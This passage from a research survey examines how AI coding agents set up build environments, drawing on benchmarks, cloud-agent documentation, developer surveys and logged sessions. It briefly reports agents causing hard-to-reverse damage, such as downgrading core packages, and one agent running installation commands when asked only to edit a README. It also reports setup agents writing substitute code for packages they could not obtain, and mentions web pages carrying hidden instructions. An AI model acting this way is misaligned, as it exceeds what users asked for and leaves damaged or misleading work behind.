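The first and last rows differ because a build can compile a bundled library and then fail on the project itself. The most common causes of failure were missing packages and mismatched versions, as in HerAgent's setup attempts.

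The choice of projects again had a large effect on the success rate. *CompileAgent* (2025) introduced an agent and tested it on 100 C and C++ projects, selected partly for their popularity. According to Zhang and colleagues, that agent compiled 89% of those projects but only about half of the ones in Build-Bench, most of which are less well known.

Finding the instructions was a large part of the task. Developers had written build instructions for 136 of the 148 projects, but for 39 of them the instructions were outside the repository, for example on a separate website. With o3-mini, the researchers' agent produced all the expected files for 48.0% of projects when it didn't search for further instructions, and for 68.2% when the researchers gave it the right ones.

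## How agents in use get their environments

The designers of a benchmark decide what its agents start with. In everyday use, that depends on where the agent runs and whether anyone has worked on the project there before. There are three main cases:

- An agent on a developer's own machine uses whatever the developer has already installed.
- A cloud agent runs on rented or vendor-owned servers. It starts from a standard image, plus any setup commands the user has supplied.
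- An agent given an unfamiliar repository, on either kind of machine, has to set up the project itself.

A benchmark's ready-made container represents the first case fairly well, and also the second if the setup commands work. The skills that setup benchmarks test matter mainly in the third. Two large studies of logged sessions show some of what agents do in practice, but they don't measure how much real work starts without a working environment.

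### On a developer's own machine

Agents such as Claude Code and Codex can run in a terminal on the developer's computer and call the programs installed there. If the developer has been working on the project, the language runtime, packages and any database are probably already in place. The agent then has little more setup to do than it would in a ready-made container.

The computer, unlike a container, keeps whatever the agent changes. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searched logged sessions for conflicts between developers and agents, and found 11 in which the agent did damage that was hard to reverse. In one, it downgraded core packages in an environment for training a model. In a benchmark, the same mistake would not lower the agent's score as long as its patch was right.

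A developer's machine also holds software that no manifest lists. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had to find out which of this software mattered for SessionFarmer, their program that turns records of real coding sessions into benchmark tasks. The records came from *SWE-chat*, in which Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collect sessions that open-source developers have agreed to log and publish. A container built only from the manifests would lack programs that these developers and their agents had used, such as `gh` (GitHub's command-line tool), `mise` (which installs and switches between versions of languages and tools) and `sqlite3` (which opens SQLite databases).

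SessionFarmer recovers such tools from the shell commands in the logs. It first shortens each command to the program's name and at most two plain arguments. A language model reads the shortened commands and the user's messages and proposes up to 12 tools that the manifests may not list. For each tool, it must cite a program in the command list or quote the user's exact words. An ordinary program then deletes any proposal whose evidence isn't in the log. Across the 242 finished tasks, this removed 42 proposals and left 362.

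Next, an agent installs the project's dependencies and the recovered tools by trial and error, and writes a Dockerfile. SessionFarmer tests the resulting image with the network off. A check command must succeed on fresh copies of the code from before and after the developer's work. The test runner must also report success for a test that passes and failure for one that fails, which catches a script that always reports success. SessionFarmer then freezes the image, and every agent that attempts the task starts from it.

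Of the 242 tasks, 179 (74%) had at least one recovered tool. These are the most common kinds:

| Kind of tool | Examples | Tasks | Repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's command-line tool | `gh` | 79 | 27 |
| Version managers | `mise`, `rustup` | 46 | 5 |
| Coding agents and programs that wrap them | `claude`, `rtk` | 25 | 8 |
| Programs that check or format code | `biome`, `ruff` | 17 | 10 |
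| Network and system utilities | `ssh`, `lsof` | 16 | 12 |
| Tools for cloud services, deployment and passwords | `vercel`, `doppler` | 16 | 7 |
| Databases and their clients | PostgreSQL, `sqlite3` | 15 | 8 |

The 74% overstates how many of these projects would fail to build from their manifests. Developers use `gh` to manage issues and proposed code changes, and few projects need it to compile or run their tests. A missing database is more serious, but databases appear in only 15 tasks. The recovered tools mostly reflect how a developer works. The developer's agent had these tools, so including them in a ready-made container makes the test more realistic.

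SessionFarmer rarely failed to set up an environment. For 182 of 338 candidate tasks, it reused one it had already built for the same repository. For the other 156, its setup agent, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, produced an acceptable image on the first try 138 times and failed all three tries only once. By contrast, SWE-rebench's older pipeline found a working setup recipe for 31% of repositories.

The newer model is probably part of the reason, but SessionFarmer also had easier material. A developer had recently been working on each project, and the log recorded which tools that person used. Lu and colleagues had already removed tasks that depended on outside credentials or special hardware. The agent also supplied its own check command, which makes the check weaker than one written by somebody else.

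### GitHub Copilot's cloud agent

A cloud agent can't rely on the software installed on a developer's own computer, so someone has to prepare its environment separately. GitHub's cloud agent, formerly called Copilot coding agent, works in a temporary environment on GitHub Actions, which many projects already use for continuous integration. The environment runs Ubuntu Linux by default.

To prepare this environment, the user adds a `copilot-setup-steps.yml` file to the repository, and GitHub Actions runs its commands before the agent starts. Users can also choose Windows or a larger machine in this file. GitHub notes on its developers' blog that a project may already have a workflow that creates a suitable environment for its tests, and recommends reusing it. SetUpAgent relied on CI files in the same way.

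Without a setup file, Copilot can look for dependencies and install them by trial and error. GitHub warns in *About customizing Copilot cloud agent's development environment* that this can be "slow and unreliable", because a language model doesn't behave the same way every time. Copilot may be unable to install some dependencies at all, such as private packages, according to an earlier version of the page, *customizing the development environment for copilot coding agent*. In Matter's experiments, setup agents often wrote a substitute for a package they couldn't obtain, so a missing private package could cause more trouble than a failed build.

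If a setup step fails, Copilot skips the remaining steps and starts work anyway. For example, if the third of five steps installs a database and fails, Copilot starts with the results of the first two and possibly some leftovers from the third. It then has to work out what is missing, and could mistake a test failure caused by the missing database for a bug in the code. Most benchmarks start the agent with either a finished environment or a nearly empty one, so they don't test how it handles a half-finished setup.

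The user may not notice the failure either. Until July 2025, users had to open the detailed logs in GitHub Actions to see the progress of the setup steps. GitHub then started showing it in the agent's own session log (GitHub, *Copilot coding agent*, 2025).

### Codex and Claude Code in the cloud

OpenAI gives its cloud agent a base image with more software. DigitalOcean's *Codex Universal* (2026), the hosting company's catalogue page for the image, lists Python, Node, Rust, Go, Ruby, PHP, Java and Swift, with versions that users can select. This covers the language runtime for many projects, much like EnvBench's preinstalled tools. The project's own packages still have to be installed, usually by a setup script.

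According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, the setup script has full internet access, but the agent that takes over afterwards has none by default. Access is off because the agent could follow instructions hidden in a web page, leak code and passwords, or download malicious software. Users can switch access on, and OpenAI advises them to allow only the sites and types of request the task needs.

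With the default setting, an agent that discovers a missing package halfway through a task can't download it, so the user has to anticipate what the project needs. The repair loops that helped HerAgent and other setup agents depend on such downloads. The default also prevents some upgrades like those DepBench tests, unless the setup script has already downloaded the new version. GitHub's cloud agent also has a firewall, which users can customise or turn off.

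Posts on OpenAI's community forum describe cases where the preparation was not enough. In *What environment does Codex Cloud (May 2025) support*, a thread from the product's launch, one user reported that the image lacked .NET, Microsoft's programming platform, so Codex could not compile the project. Another could not reach the server that supplied the packages for a Python project's tests. In *Codex cloud agent unable to install pnpm dependencies*, one user wanted Codex to run and fix failing tests, and another explained that `npm install` had to go in the setup script. A third followed the advice and still got an error from one package.

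A working setup script can also fail intermittently. In *Codex cloud*, a user estimated that network problems stopped the script about 30% of the time, though a retry usually worked. The user had wanted Codex to correct a small style problem, but the build failed because packages were missing. These complaints come from a few people, and some date from the product's first weeks, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

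Anthropic offers similar controls for Claude Code on the web, which runs sessions in the cloud and is still a research preview. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* lists network access levels, environment variables, setup scripts and caching as options. Caching presumably lets later sessions reuse a prepared environment.

All three companies therefore give users a way to prepare the environment before the agent begins. A setup script also records what someone has learned about the project, much like the BootstrapAgent folder that shortened Claude Code's preparation. But the official documentation describes how setup is meant to work, and users may never write the script. A cloud agent without one is in much the same position as an agent given an unfamiliar repository.

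### Who sets up the environment

*How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) analyses what four prominent programmers wrote in 2025 about working with agents. The four disagree about how much of the setup to give to the agent.

In several examples, the agent did the setup. Simon Willison wanted to run DeepSeek-OCR, a newly released model, on an NVIDIA Spark, a computer whose ARM64 processor made the machine-learning software harder to install. He started a fresh Docker container and told Claude Code to get the model running. It succeeded after 40 minutes and three further prompts, while Willison did other things. Armin Ronacher used Claude to set up cloud infrastructure and reported that it took a few days instead of weeks. Claude also fixed setup problems as they came up. In another case, it took an hour to change how all of Ronacher's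 tests start their PostgreSQL database.

In other examples, a person prepared the agent's tools. Willison installed a screenshot program for an agent and described it in the agent's instruction file. Peter Steinberger configured the web version of Codex by hand, and found it annoying to set up and partly broken.

Ververs and colleagues distinguish these two kinds of environment and conclude that the accounts do not support a single answer. In the cloud, however, the two are hard to separate, because one setup script prepares both the environment where the agent works and the project's dependencies. The accounts also come from highly skilled early adopters who chose which experiences to publish. They show that an agent could handle a difficult installation in 2025, but provide little evidence of how often ordinary users ask for one or how often such installations fail.

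The researchers also surveyed developers in August and September 2026, asking who should do each of 19 kinds of task. Of the 242 people whose answers they kept, they classed 171 as agent users, who had to use coding agents at least monthly and name at least one such tool. These are the answers to the two questions about environments:

| Task and group | Mainly or only the human | Both about equally | Mainly or only the agent |
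|---|---|---|---|
| Designing environments and safety limits, agent users | 69% | 17% | 14% |
| Carrying out setup once the environment is chosen, agent users | 22% | 17% | 61% |
| Carrying out setup once the environment is chosen, non-users | 63% | 21% | 16% |

Most agent users want to decide what the environment should be and leave the installation to the agent. Answers on installation were split, with fewer people in the middle than on either side. The question covered both a project's packages and the agent's own tools, so some respondents may have been thinking of one and some of the other.

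The survey records what people think should happen rather than what they do. It also doesn't represent developers in general, because Ververs and colleagues recruited through personal contacts and LinkedIn groups, and 63% of those who named a country worked in Germany. Still, if many users hand installation over to agents, the agents' setup skill matters even for people who know their projects well.

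### How often setup comes up

Logs of real sessions are the most direct evidence of how agents get their environments, but their categories don't separate setup from other work. Baumann and colleagues collected almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public repositories, containing about 2 million tool calls (individual actions such as reading a file or running a command). They put 5.9% of these calls in a category for build, run and package-manager commands, including `npm`, `cargo`, `python` and `make`.

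The true share of calls used for setup could be higher or lower than 5.9%, because the researchers sorted commands by program rather than purpose. The figure includes both `npm install`, which installs packages, and `npm test`, which runs tests. It leaves out setup done with Docker commands, which are in a general category (15.7% of all calls), and downloads with `curl` or `wget`, which are in a network category (1.6%).

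None of the labels for users' requests is for installation. The labels include understanding code (18.2% of prompts), working with version control (12.6%) and debugging (12.1%). Requests to set up a project may be spread over several labels or be among the 31.5% marked "other".

Agents sometimes run installation commands that the user didn't request. In one logged session, a user asked the agent to update a README, and the agent began running installation commands instead. The user interrupted it and repeated the request word for word. Counting every installation command as necessary setup would wrongly include cases like this one.

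Failed setups are probably underrepresented in these logs. The recording tool saves a session with the code that the developer commits, so the collection leaves out sessions where the developer gave up and kept nothing, as someone who couldn't get a project to build might well do. The participants are also early adopters who publish their code, and about 16% of the sessions come from the repository of Entire, the company that makes the tool.

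Tang and colleagues used a language model to search 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from an earlier release of SWE-chat, for occasions when a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. They found 16,118. In 2.87% of these, the problem was what they call an operational error, such as a command that didn't suit the operating system, a wrong file path or a check run on the wrong target. The share was 4.32% for agents in a terminal and 2.09% for agents in a code editor. Of the 1,372 occasions when the agent damaged something, 2.11%, or about 29, involved the environment or its configuration.

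Setup may still be hard despite these low figures, because users have nothing to object to when an agent repairs a failed installation without help. Agents seem relatively good at noticing such errors, since the shell usually reports them at once. Where the log shows how an operational error was resolved, the agent corrected it without being told to about a fifth of the time, compared with 3% for problems of all kinds. A build failure can also be counted in a different category if the agent blames the wrong cause.

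Operational errors also tended to recur. When two consecutive sessions in a repository both contained a conflict, the second was about four times as likely as usual to have an operational error if the first had one. Tang and colleagues suggest that such problems recur until someone deals with the source. A badly configured machine would produce this pattern, but so would an agent that keeps using the same wrong path.

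The complaints about installation instructions in Aghajani and colleagues' 2020 survey predate coding agents. They are also about documentation, and don't measure how often people start work on a project that isn't installed yet. Someone might struggle with the instructions once and then work in the same environment for years.

SWE-chat could give a better estimate, because it keeps the commands themselves and much of their output. Researchers could check whether each session's first attempt to build or test the project failed because something was missing, and how many commands the agent then used to install it. Separating a developer's first session in a repository from later ones would show how much of this work happens only once. The count would still leave out sessions that developers abandoned, so it would probably be too low.
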